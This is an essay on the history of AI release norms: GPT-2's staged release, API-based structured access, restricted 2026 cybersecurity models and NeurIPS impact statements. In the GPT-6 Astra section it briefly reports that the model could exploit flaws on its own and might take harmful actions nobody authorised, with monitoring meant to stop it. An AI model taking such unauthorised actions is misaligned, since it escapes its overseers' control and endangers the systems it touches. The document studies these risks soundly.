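The smaller models were a fairly good guide to some properties of the larger ones. The credibility of their text rose steadily with size, and a simple detector's accuracy fell from 88% on the smallest model's text to 74% on the largest's. But OpenAI had seen almost no misuse at any stage, so it had no trend to extrapolate. It also thought misuse would become more likely once models wrote more reliably, or once someone built an easy interface for producing text in bulk. Misuse could therefore have stayed rare through several releases and then increased suddenly.

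Staging can still reveal uses that a developer did not expect. In 2021 OpenAI also used staged release for CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. People soon used it to steer programs that generate pictures, and a member of OpenAI's policy team told Shevlane that this had not been high on the team's list of concerns. These users worked openly, however, and someone with criminal intentions would be more likely to hide what they were doing.

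### Other groups build their own versions

The third assumption, that nobody else would release an equivalent model first, was first tested in late May 2019, when a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI published Grover after less than two months of work. Participants in the team's study trusted Grover's propaganda more than propaganda written by people. Like OpenAI, the team held back its largest model, but it published the training code and gave the model to researchers who asked by email. The lead author, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane that he checked applicants by searching for their names on Google. In September the team released the largest Grover publicly, arguing that this would do little harm because similar models were already available.

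In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had rebuilt the largest GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it and used around $43,000 worth of free computing from Google. He said the code OpenAI had published was about 80% of what he needed. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, explained the possible misuses to him in more detail, but Leahy still leaned towards publishing.

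Leahy then spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make extremely capable AI safe. The researcher thought that releasing GPT-2 would do little direct harm, but that the field needed to get used to caution before more dangerous systems arrived. This convinced Leahy, who did not want to be famous as the first person to break a new norm. His model had turned out weaker than GPT-2, but in *Addendum*, a note on its quality, he argued that releasing it would probably still have some effect and would undermine his message. So the norm restrained someone outside the established laboratories, but only after two long conversations, and fear of GPT-2 did not persuade him.

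Nobody had a similar conversation with Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University. In August they published a 1.5-billion-parameter replica that generally scored slightly below the largest GPT-2 but above the 774-million-parameter version. They had used free computing worth about $500,000 to train ten models, and the first turned out best. Gokaslan thought a patient person could do the same for under $10,000. In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a slightly larger model that gave users more control over what it wrote. Some critics had said GPT-2 was too hard to control to be misused effectively, so CTRL removed one reason not to worry.

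OpenAI's third assumption had therefore failed by the time it released the full model. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release. A senior staff member admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had also contributed to the decision to publish.

Shevlane nonetheless calls the release a partial success, because he estimates that a malicious person had to wait four to seven months to download a comparable model. Several companies cooperated. Hugging Face and AI21 Labs, two language technology companies, chose not to release models larger than those already public. The chip maker NVIDIA trained an 8.3-billion-parameter model and published the code but not the weights, which an OpenAI employee attributed to fear of bad publicity. Shevlane argues that companies could hold back research more easily than universities because they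 review papers internally and can block publication.

Commercial competition worked against the delay. Google's cloud business gave free computing to Leahy, the Brown students and the Grover team. Gokaslan believed Google wanted to show off how easily researchers could train such models on its chips. The restrictions also encouraged copying. The Grover team and the Brown students had wanted to study GPT-2, and built their own models when they could not get the access they needed.

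### Hype, replication and futility

The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* describes a flurry of media coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release". CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, later recalled that in 2019 many machine learning researchers criticised what they saw as a deliberate effort to create hype, while people working on AI policy mostly welcomed the staged release of GPT-2. OpenAI had briefed journalists before other scientists and was raising money at the time, which added to the researchers' suspicion.

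OpenAI replied that it wanted to start a discussion about publishing, and that governments and the public needed to take part. This partly concedes the charge, because OpenAI did want attention. The interviews suggest that staff were sincerely worried, but cannot rule out publicity or money as additional motives.

Researchers also complained that they could not replicate or verify OpenAI's work without the full model. OpenAI answered with its four partnerships and a large set of sample texts. Solaiman and colleagues explained that each additional partner made a leak more likely. But four groups could study only a fraction of what the wider field could. Shevlane thinks the arrangement would have been stronger if outsiders had had a better way to do research. OpenAI later offered its next model, GPT-3, through an interface that partly solved this problem.

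Others thought the delay was futile. An assistant professor at New York University predicted that one person with enough computing power could reproduce GPT-2 within a month or two. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), published the day after the announcement, treated reproduction as a matter of scale, noting that the previous GPT had needed only eight graphics processors for a month and that GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters.

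OpenAI had said from the start that others could reproduce its work. It claimed only that its release strategy would limit how many did so at first and give people time to discuss the implications. A full-size replica took six months to appear, so there was a delay, though a short one. Researchers used some of that time to build detectors, but none was accurate enough to solve the problem.

### What is both new and dangerous?

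Even if everyone had cooperated, OpenAI would still have had to decide which model to hold back. Shevlane calls this the identification problem. The developer has to pick out a risky ability that people cannot already get elsewhere.

This is hard because AI usually advances through many small improvements. One researcher mocked OpenAI by pointing out that GPT-2 had lowered the record perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles by only 0.8, from 18.3 to 17.48. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Yet on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, perplexity had fallen from 99 to 8.6. Neither number measures how much easier it had become to write a convincing fake article, which was what worried OpenAI.

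When a laboratory says its model is dangerously new, it also claims to have made a breakthrough. Many academics already thought that company laboratories took too much credit for shared progress, so they read OpenAI's warning as boasting. Even a laboratory that sincerely wants to warn people can hardly avoid seeming to boast.

The need to show that a model adds something new also affects which dangers a developer discusses. For example, language models can help a government search and classify private messages. But Google's BERT, which was already public, did such tasks about as well, so withholding GPT-2 would have made little difference. OpenAI concentrated on text generation, where GPT-2 was clearly ahead. That focus was reasonable for a release decision, but it made surveillance a smaller part of the debate than its seriousness might justify.

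### Four views of science and society

Staged release assumes that researchers can influence how their work affects society and should watch what happens after they publish. In his interviews, on social media and in Salesforce's account of releasing CTRL, Shevlane found four views that conflicted with these assumptions.

Some researchers saw their job as producing knowledge, which they thought almost always benefits society. The most senior researcher at one large corporate lab could not imagine building a model that would do more harm than good. Shevlane objects that a trained model is also a tool, and that its makers often know little about how it works internally.

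Others accepted that AI could do harm but thought that only governments, or society as a whole, could prevent it. One professor argued that even a pen can be used to stab someone in the eye, and that social conditions determine whether a technology is harmful. Salesforce's researchers similarly thought that later users mattered more than the original developer, because they estimated that training GPT-2 had cost $250,000, while adapting an existing model to a new task could cost as little as $3. A member of OpenAI's policy team drew the opposite conclusion from the same gap. If few groups can afford to train a model, those groups are in a good position to control its use, and they give up that position when they publish the weights. This argument weakens as training gets cheaper, and students with a sponsor could already afford to train GPT-2.

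A third view treats the public as a danger to science. Researchers feared that exaggerated claims would lead to disappointment and lost funding, and some also worried about alarming people. They were much happier to warn the public that AI systems make mistakes than to warn that progress itself might be dangerous. On this view, OpenAI's mistake was raising the alarm in the press, whether or not it was right to hold the model back.

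The last view is that society should take part in the decision. Salesforce presented its release of CTRL this way because it had consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with many member organisations. Shevlane found that the members played no part. The Partnership's staff supplied a list of questions, which Salesforce answered privately, keeping the answers confidential. The staff did not recommend releasing the model. The Partnership had no procedure for public participation in 2019, though the case does not show that such participation is impossible.

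### What the lack of observed misuse could establish

Finding no misuse is informative only to the extent that OpenAI would have noticed it. If OpenAI had initially thought there was a 50% chance that ordinary spammers were misusing GPT-2, and an 80% chance that it would notice if they were, seeing nothing should have lowered the first figure to about 17%. If it had also put the chance of misuse by a government at 50%, but had only a 5% chance of noticing, seeing nothing should have lowered that figure only to about 49%. These numbers are invented, but they fit OpenAI's conclusion that less capable attackers were a less immediate threat than it had thought, and that it could not draw a conclusion about the most capable ones.

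The evidence also came mostly from the smaller models. OpenAI could not observe how people would use the largest model at scale until after publishing it, when it was too late to take the model back. The company could not tell whether attackers had stayed away because GPT-2 was not useful enough, because the best version was unavailable, or because they had not yet learned to use it. The results supported cautious further release, but they did not show that GPT-2 had been safe to publish in February.

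Text generation soon improved far beyond GPT-2. In 2020 GPT-3 could write news articles that readers generally could not tell from real ones. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, noted that training a model of GPT-2's class now cost about $20 and that much larger models were openly available. Spammers, fraudsters and propagandists have since taken up language models. OpenAI was therefore broadly right about how people would misuse the technology, but this does not show that GPT-2 was good enough to be misused in those ways. Willison quotes an essay by Clark, who had left for the rival laboratory Anthropic. Clark compared the decision to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

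## Why did laboratories move from publishing models to controlling access to them?

Once OpenAI had published the full GPT-2, it could no longer decide who used the model or for what. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many. OpenAI kept this model's weights on its own servers and in June 2020 began to offer access through an API. Customers sent in text, and the service returned a continuation.

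### How the GPT-3 interface worked

Users had to apply for access, and OpenAI first admitted a limited group of testers, including Reddit and researchers at the Middlebury Institute. A customer building a product then had to pass a second review before launching it. According to OpenAI (2020), the reviewers asked how risky the product was, who would use it and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. They paid particular attention to how open-ended the product was, because one that lets anyone generate large amounts of text on any subject is easy to misuse. Customers could reduce this risk by limiting the length or topic of the output, filtering it, or having a person check it.

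*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes how OpenAI sorted proposed uses of GPT-3. It considered some generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and banned others, such as spam. It judged the rest, including social media posts, case by case. OpenAI was unlikely to approve an open-ended chatbot but would probably approve one that answered only mathematics questions. A developer could build the mathematics chatbot by placing each user's question after a few sample questions and answers, one of which showed the chatbot declining a question about a presidential election. GPT-3 would then tend to follow the pattern. OpenAI could see the text that customers' programs sent, so in theory it could notice if a developer later dropped the restriction.

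OpenAI said it would cut off customers who used the model for harassment, deception, spam or fake grassroots campaigns. It could also change the rules as it learned more.

OpenAI gave three reasons for offering an API instead of open-sourcing the models. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so expensive to run that, without an API, only larger companies could have used them. An API also let OpenAI respond to misuse, while it could not restrict access to an open-source model that turned out to be harmful.

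All three reasons favour the same design, so we cannot tell from the design which of them mattered most. OpenAI kept a waiting list for more than a year and presumably lost customers as a result, which suggests that caution had some influence. But companies also start small for commercial reasons.

The interface gave OpenAI evidence of misuse that it had lacked with GPT-2. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had detected and stopped hundreds of people or groups who tried to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and users acting out racist fantasies. It had capped the length of outputs because earlier propaganda campaigns had involved people writing long misleading articles by hand. When it tested longer outputs, it found that the caps had little effect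 on how often users broke the rules. Its staff came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater danger.

These findings cover only the misuse that OpenAI caught. OpenAI did not say how many customers it had or how much misuse it might have missed. Still, the findings show that a company running its own model can discover that it guarded against the wrong thing and change its rules while the model is in use.

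### The argument for structured access

Shevlane calls this kind of arrangement structured access. He thought the debate about publication norms had focused too much on which information to share or withhold. Model weights are information, since people can copy and inspect them, but on a suitable computer they are also a tool that can write an essay or sort social media posts by political view. A developer can let people use the tool in certain ways without giving them the weights.

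He argued that withholding part of the information works well for facts. A government, for example, can reveal how many warheads it has and keep other things secret. But partial withholding works badly for knowledge of how to do something, because the same knowledge serves good and bad purposes. A user who knows too little cannot use the technology at all, and there is no "sweet spot" at which they know enough to do only the good things.

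Shevlane gives the example of Microsoft's chatbot DialoGPT. Its developers worried that it often produced offensive or biased replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to make it generate text. People could not use the chatbot at all unless they found a substitute for that code online, which gave them full use of it, including the offensive replies. Shevlane accepts that people determined enough to find the missing code might be more responsible on average, but he considers this a very imprecise way to control use.

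Disclosure is also hard to limit or reverse. A developer cannot take back a file that people have already downloaded, and those people can pass it on to others whom the developer would have refused. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* summarizes this argument and connects it with the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that by the time people can see a technology's effects, it is too late to undo them. A developer who keeps the weights can withdraw the model or restrict what it does when problems appear.

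For structured access to work, a developer needs two kinds of control. One kind, use controls, determines who may use the system and what they may do with it. For example, a developer that does not want its language model to diagnose illness could change the model itself by removing medical text from the training data, or it could vet users and turn away anyone who plans to use the model for diagnosis.

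Controls on modification and reproduction stop people from getting around the use controls. If the developer in this example published the weights, someone could train the model further on medical text and restore the missing ability. If it published the training code and data, someone could build a new version without the restriction. Shevlane does not count the staged release of GPT-2 as structured access, because OpenAI did not control modification and the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless tasks.

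Researchers have tried to build such controls into models that run on a user's own machine. One method makes a network so sensitive that changing its weights ruins its performance, and another encrypts the weights so that the model works well only with a secret key. Self-driving cars may need such methods because they cannot rely on a constant internet connection. But Shevlane thought that controlling software on someone else's computer would always be difficult, and that a hosted service was the better option. Users can still collect a hosted model's answers and train an imitation on them, but the developer can make this harder by limiting how many requests each user sends.

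### How long before others built the same thing?

OpenAI's rules for GPT-3 mattered only while people had no equivalent model to download. That period had lasted about six months for GPT-2, but GPT-3 was much harder to copy.

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* follows the spread of GPT-3 and eight similar models. It estimates that the computing for GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, with a 90% chance that the true figure was between $5 million and $33 million. Including experiments and failed attempts raises the estimate to $49 million. The report also estimates an 85% chance that no university, independent group or very small company publicly built a comparable model by itself in the two years after GPT-3's publication. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, tried to replicate GPT-3 but had not succeeded.

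| Event | Months after GPT-3's publication in May 2020 |
|---|---|
| DeepMind produces a better model, Gopher, but does not release it | 7 |
| Meta completes a replication, OPT-175B, and lets approved researchers download it | 23 |

Meta's final training run cost an estimated $1.7 million, about a seventh of the figure for GPT-3, partly because newer chips were more efficient. By July 2022 anyone could also download BLOOM, a similar model. For about two years, therefore, the interface let OpenAI control how most people used a model of this kind. It did not stop DeepMind, a well-funded rival, from building a better one within months.

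Rethink Priorities found that the main obstacle to building a GPT-3-like model was the cost of computing, followed by a shortage of people with the right experience. A lack of data or ideas was a much smaller obstacle. Google and DeepMind already had the computers and the staff, and seem to have mainly lacked the knowledge that such a model would be so useful, which OpenAI supplied by publishing its results. Publicity about GPT-3's abilities did more than any other factor to speed up the development of similar models. An API protects the weights, but competitors can still see from it that a model is worth copying.

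Once a model's weights are public, using it is cheap. The study estimated that generating 150 million words would cost about $4,000 through OpenAI's API but only $240 in computing with BLOOM, although BLOOM would also take a skilled graduate about three months to set up. Producing as much text as 1% of all posts on Twitter for a year would cost a propagandist roughly $160,000 in computing and $250,000 in labour. Far more people could afford this than could afford to train the model. The study therefore recommended that efforts to limit the spread of such models concentrate on their development.

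Most of these figures are rough estimates by one researcher who favoured more restrictive publication. The dates are firmer, and they support the fairly modest claim that controlled access delays wide availability for as long as training is expensive and nobody who can afford it publishes the weights. Meta ended the delay by choosing to share, which OpenAI's rules could not have prevented.

### Who should decide who gets access?

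A common objection to structured access is that it concentrates power. The companies decide which uses are acceptable, they have a commercial interest in those decisions, and outsiders may have no way to challenge them.

Shevlane replied that a company need not make these decisions alone. Governments could forbid developers to provide AI for certain uses, much as they ban shops from selling alcohol to children. They could also set standards for who may use which abilities. A neutral organisation could also host models from many developers and decide who gets access to them. This would help universities, which often cannot afford to run such a service.

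He also questioned whether publishing a model distributes power. People who download it can use it as they like, but they have no say in how others use it. If democratic control means deciding together what a technology is for, open release makes that control harder, because it leaves no point at which a collective decision could take effect. Powerless people also don't necessarily benefit most from wide availability. Handcuffs are easy to buy, but this has not given ordinary people the police's power to arrest, and an employee who obtained workplace surveillance software could hardly use it on the boss.

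The first reply shows what could be done, but it does not defend what companies did at the time, since OpenAI made its own decisions about GPT-3. The second understates the value of having an alternative. A customer whose application OpenAI rejected in 2020 had no comparable model to use. After BLOOM came out, the same customer could run a similar model without anyone's permission. Having that alternative limits a company's power, even though it gives nobody a vote, and it equally limits the company's ability to stop a spammer.

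### Claude Mythos Preview and a head start for defenders

By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic routinely sold access to models whose weights they kept private. In April, Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available.

Anthropic explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026) why it restricted access to one of its models. The company said the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic expected models with similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to developers who would not take care with them, so it wanted defenders to find and repair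 as many flaws as possible first.

The same reasoning supports warning privately about software flaws, as Anthropic also did for the individual flaws. It publicly described some that maintainers had already repaired. For many others it published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that would let it prove later that it had known about a flaw without revealing the flaw now.

The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Partners were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and to share what they learned where they could.

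In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, each of which had to meet the company's security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the new members. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that they included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

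Later that month Anthropic released a version for everyone, Claude Fable 5, which blocked some high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology and passed them to another model. Vetted partners received Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the 2026 successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model. They differ in their safeguards, so the company's judgement of a customer determines what the customer can make the model do.

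Reviewers of proposed GPT-3 applications could often tell a bad one from a good one, because a spam generator looks different from a keyword extractor. This is much harder in security work, where an attacker and a defender may both ask for a program that exploits the same flaw. Access therefore depends more on who is asking and whether they have permission to test the affected system.

Anthropic has also tried giving defenders a model's results without direct access to the model. From August, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan code they owned and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the risk is highest when users can instruct the model directly. These customers could not ask it to write an attack. This comes closer to separating good uses from bad ones than GPT-3's rules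 did, but it still depends on customers scanning only their own code, since a list of someone else's unpatched flaws would be useful to an attacker.

### GPT-6 Astra and its selected testers

OpenAI gave more people access early on. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* reports that in April OpenAI planned to extend a specialised model to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams who had verified their identity. In August it reorganised its Daybreak programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with looser safeguards for defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for security research.

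GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to grade dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In tests, it built an attack that escaped a web browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer.

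OpenAI said that malicious people might use Astra to attack important systems, and that the model might itself take harmful actions nobody had authorised. Restricting customers' access mainly addresses the first danger. OpenAI relied on training the model to respect limits, and on monitoring that could stop it, to address the second.

OpenAI planned to release Astra to the general public with its cyber safeguards on. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work, with access through Daybreak Blue to follow. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work and would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended. In November it gave selected Daybreak Red customers GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised security research. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6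 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, early users included Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, and OpenAI backed a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources.

Anthropic set out its own terms in October in the rules of its *Cyber Verification Program*. The table compares the two companies' tiers. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

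| Tier | Who may apply | Main permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Penetration testing, writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Testing critical systems such as power grids |
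| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Finding flaws, reviewing code, checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations and individuals | Testing exploits, advanced research on flaws |

Anthropic asks individual applicants for a government identity document and sometimes a live photograph. A firm that wants Red Team Access must provide evidence such as professional accreditation and confirm that it carries out background checks. Members generally have to let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse. Shivam reports in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* that OpenAI similarly requires identity checks, monitoring and legal declarations.

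### Complaints from defenders, and how much time restriction buys

In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described organisations spending two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security companies had long competed through skill, data and equipment, and now they also needed an AI company's approval. Axios noted that selective access let the two companies keep dangerous abilities from criminals while finding a way to profit from those abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI considered defensive security sales a critical source of revenue. As with GPT-3, controlling access served both safety and profit, although Anthropic's free credits and OpenAI's subsidies reduce richer applicants' advantage.

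Defenders also complained about being refused. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many met high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI's own figures, which Shivam cites, vary widely by customer tier. On a set of requests that included bypassing login checks and linking several exploits together, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2% through Daybreak Blue, while the specialised model in Daybreak Red completed 95%. These are offensive tasks, so OpenAI may have intended the low figure for Blue, but a defender may have to do the same things to prove that a flaw is dangerous.

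Some security researchers argued that these limits put them at a disadvantage because attackers could use open-weight models with the safeguards removed while defenders waited for approval, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. The complaint is strongest if open-weight models are nearly as good as the restricted ones. If they are much worse, restriction still keeps the most powerful attacks out of most criminals' reach. Outsiders have trouble judging the size of the gap because much of the evidence about the restricted models' abilities comes from the companies that sell them.

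The restriction also has to last long enough for defenders to benefit from it. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. OpenAI gave Astra its Critical rating less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The two companies used different tests, so this does not prove that the models are equal, but the timing is similar to that of GPT-3, which DeepMind surpassed after seven months. Astra came with safeguards, but attackers gain much more when someone publishes the weights of a comparable model, which happened about two years after GPT-3.

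By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said the slow part was now checking, reporting and patching them. Until a flaw is patched, an attacker who finds it independently can still exploit it. Access to Mythos therefore most helps organisations with enough people to make the repairs, but many widely used programs depend on volunteers. Partly for this reason, Anthropic has offered credits and donations to open-source projects.

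Outsiders have gained some influence over who gets access. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large security projects of this kind, and it now reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. The government has also overruled the company by using export controls to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It later approved restoring Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. For the lower tiers, Anthropic still chooses the members, and its terms let it narrow or withdraw anyone's access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

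## What happened when conferences asked authors to state the harms of their work?

OpenAI could decide which customers used GPT-3, but a conference can't control who uses a method once it has published the paper. It can only choose which papers to accept and tell authors what to include in them. In 2020 the NeurIPS organisers began using both powers to make researchers think about harm.

The idea came from Brent Hecht and colleagues, who complained in 2018 that computer science papers described the benefits of research and left out the harms. They wanted peer reviewers to expect papers to discuss both. They were concerned about large harms, including threats to democracy and the effect of automation on jobs.

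Criticism of particular papers was a more immediate problem for the organisers. In 2019, NeurIPS published a paper on generating a picture of someone's face from a recording of their voice, and a well-known AI ethics researcher attacked it on Twitter as transphobic. Critics also objected to a paper on predicting whether a news photograph came from a left-leaning or a right-leaning publication. One of the 2020 organisers told Shevlane that the previous committee had passed the matter on to them to deal with.

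### The 2020 rules

NeurIPS required authors to include a statement of their work's potential broader impact, covering "both positive and negative outcomes". The statement did not count towards the page limit, and authors of very theoretical or general work could write that it did not apply. A poor statement would not get a paper rejected, but a good one could help a paper that raised ethical concerns.

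Technical reviewers, or the area chair who oversaw them, could flag such a paper for a separate ethics review. If the paper was otherwise likely to be accepted, people with expertise in ethics then examined it. VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts* (2020) quotes Michael Littman as saying that acceptance would also depend on their approval. He expected the norms for impact statements to take shape over several conferences. The organisers deliberately gave authors little guidance because they hoped the first year's statements would serve as precedents.

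Ethics reviewers examined 13 papers submitted to NeurIPS 2020, and the conference rejected four of them, according to an account by the organisers that Shevlane cites. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change* (2020) also reported four rejections. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues contradict both accounts in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022), writing that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds until 2021. Either way, there were few such rejections compared with the roughly 1,900 papers the conference accepted.

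### What authors wrote, and what they left out

In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) extracted the statements from all 1,898 papers in the published proceedings. The average statement was 169 words long, or about seven sentences. The shortest read "Not applicable", and the longest, in the GPT-3 paper, ran to 4,337 words and covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail.

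Ashurst and colleagues checked how many authors had effectively declined to write a statement. They counted every statement over 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter ones. They judged 185 of these to be opt-outs, about 10% of all papers, though some were hard to classify. The opt-out rate varied a lot between subjects.

| Subject area | Papers | Opted out | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
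| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 words |
| Optimization | 125 | 24% | 118 words |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 words |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 words |

Three-quarters of the theory papers included some kind of statement even though their authors probably did not have to write one. This suggests at least some willingness to take part, but the length of a statement is a poor measure of how much thought went into it. Abuhamad and Rheault surveyed authors and found that the vast majority had spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half had spent less than one.

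Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample of 300 statements to see which harms and other effects they covered. Ashurst and colleagues report that 24% discussed bias, 21% robustness and reliability, and 19% privacy. The environment and interpretability (whether people can understand how a system reaches its answers) each came up in 10%, and labour in 6%. Some authors mentioned no negative effects, and others discussed only the effects on their own technical field. One paper considered only effects within about the next six months.

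The statements also tended to be more positive than negative. Ashurst and colleagues counted an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative" per statement. They call this a crude measure, because an author can describe a benefit, such as a method that could help hospitals, without using any of the listed words.

The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues suggests that researchers cared about some of the harms they left out of their statements. Researchers in the survey rated mass surveillance among the five most important AI problems for companies and governments to manage over the next ten years. Yet the word "surveillance" appears only 79 times in the 1,898 statements, compared with 403 times for "privacy". The two groups of researchers were different, and some authors may have treated surveillance as a privacy problem, but the comparison fits the idea that people can worry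 about a danger in general without connecting it to their own paper. The format of the statements may not explain every omission. Researchers in the survey rated the risks of competition between the United States and China far below every other issue, so few would probably have written about it in any format.

### Objections from authors

Many authors disliked the requirement. Some told Abuhamad and Rheault that it burdened already overworked people, or that they were not qualified to predict social effects. One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Some supporters said the most valuable part was the thinking it forced them to do.

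An academic who works on general training methods told Shevlane that the requirement encouraged poor discussion, because authors who want their papers accepted avoid saying anything a reviewer might dispute. In this researcher's experience, people wrote that a more efficient training method might reduce carbon emissions because it seemed expected, not because they had weighed the harms and benefits. Company researchers had another reason to be bland. Several people told Shevlane that lawyers and publicity staff would check their statements, since a journalist could easily turn a frank one into a headline.

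Another critic agreed that researchers should consider long-term effects but thought they should do so at a larger scale than the single paper. A defender of the statements conceded that this might be right, but worried that most people would never do it unless it was built into the scientific process. This is a fair defence, because a rule for every submission also reaches researchers with little interest in AI ethics. Shevlane attended a NeurIPS workshop on broader impacts in 2020, and his impression was that most of the audience already had a keen interest in the subject.

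The organisers' reply to theorists was less convincing. One organiser told Shevlane that a mathematical proof is so many steps away from its eventual use that speculating about it would achieve little. But the same is true of much of what NeurIPS publishes. Only 15% of the 2020 papers were mainly about applications, and a general method may eventually matter far more than a specific application.

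### A softer rule in 2021

The next year's organisers said that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it. The organisers replaced the compulsory section with a checklist that asked, among other things, whether authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society. They still expected this discussion but let authors decide where to put it. The discussion now counted towards the page limit, which rose from eight pages to nine, so authors could use the extra page for something else.

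Liu and colleagues searched the 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a statement in 768 of them (32.9%). They then read 12 of the other 1,566 papers and found no discussion that the search had missed. Because the sample was so small, the search could still have missed a discussion in about a fifth of the 1,566. Even then, fewer than half of all the 2021 papers would have discussed their effects on society, compared with about 90% the year before.

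Authors who did write something often attributed the harm to things outside their control. In a random sample of 231 statements, 14% mentioned malicious users and 18% warned about using the method in the wrong setting. Only 11% proposed a way to reduce a harm they had named, and 2% reported that the authors had carried one out. Although authors were now asked specifically about negative effects, 36% of statements discussed positive ones, usually alongside the harms.

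Meanwhile the ethics review grew. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, report that the organisers recruited 105 ethics reviewers and that technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. Ethics reviewers now commented on flagged papers whether or not they were likely to be accepted, because the organisers wanted the process to be "educational, not prohibitive". The organisers accepted eight papers on condition that the authors made changes, and all eight eventually appeared. They rejected one other paper because its authors could not realistically make the necessary changes before the final-version deadline.

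Whether a paper was flagged depended heavily on who read it. As an experiment, NeurIPS sent 882 submissions to two separate committees. One flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three were on both lists. Flagging at random would have produced an overlap of less than one paper on average, so the committees were responding to something in the papers, but not very reliably. Some reviewers flagged papers simply because they disliked them. Others missed papers on surveillance, which the organisers found late in the process by searching for keywords.

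The ethics experts disagreed too. In about a quarter of the papers with two ethics reviews, one reviewer saw an ethical issue and the other saw none, based on figures from Bengio and colleagues.

### Why reviewers mostly asked for more words

Liu and colleagues also read the 96 public ethics reviews from 2021, which covered 50 papers. Reviewers recommended adding material to the paper in two-thirds of the reviews and removing material in only 6%. They asked authors to identify or discuss an ethical issue more fully in about half, and asked for something aimed at reducing harm in 27%. The reviews of another 215 papers, all rejected, were private, and reviewers may have been stricter with those.

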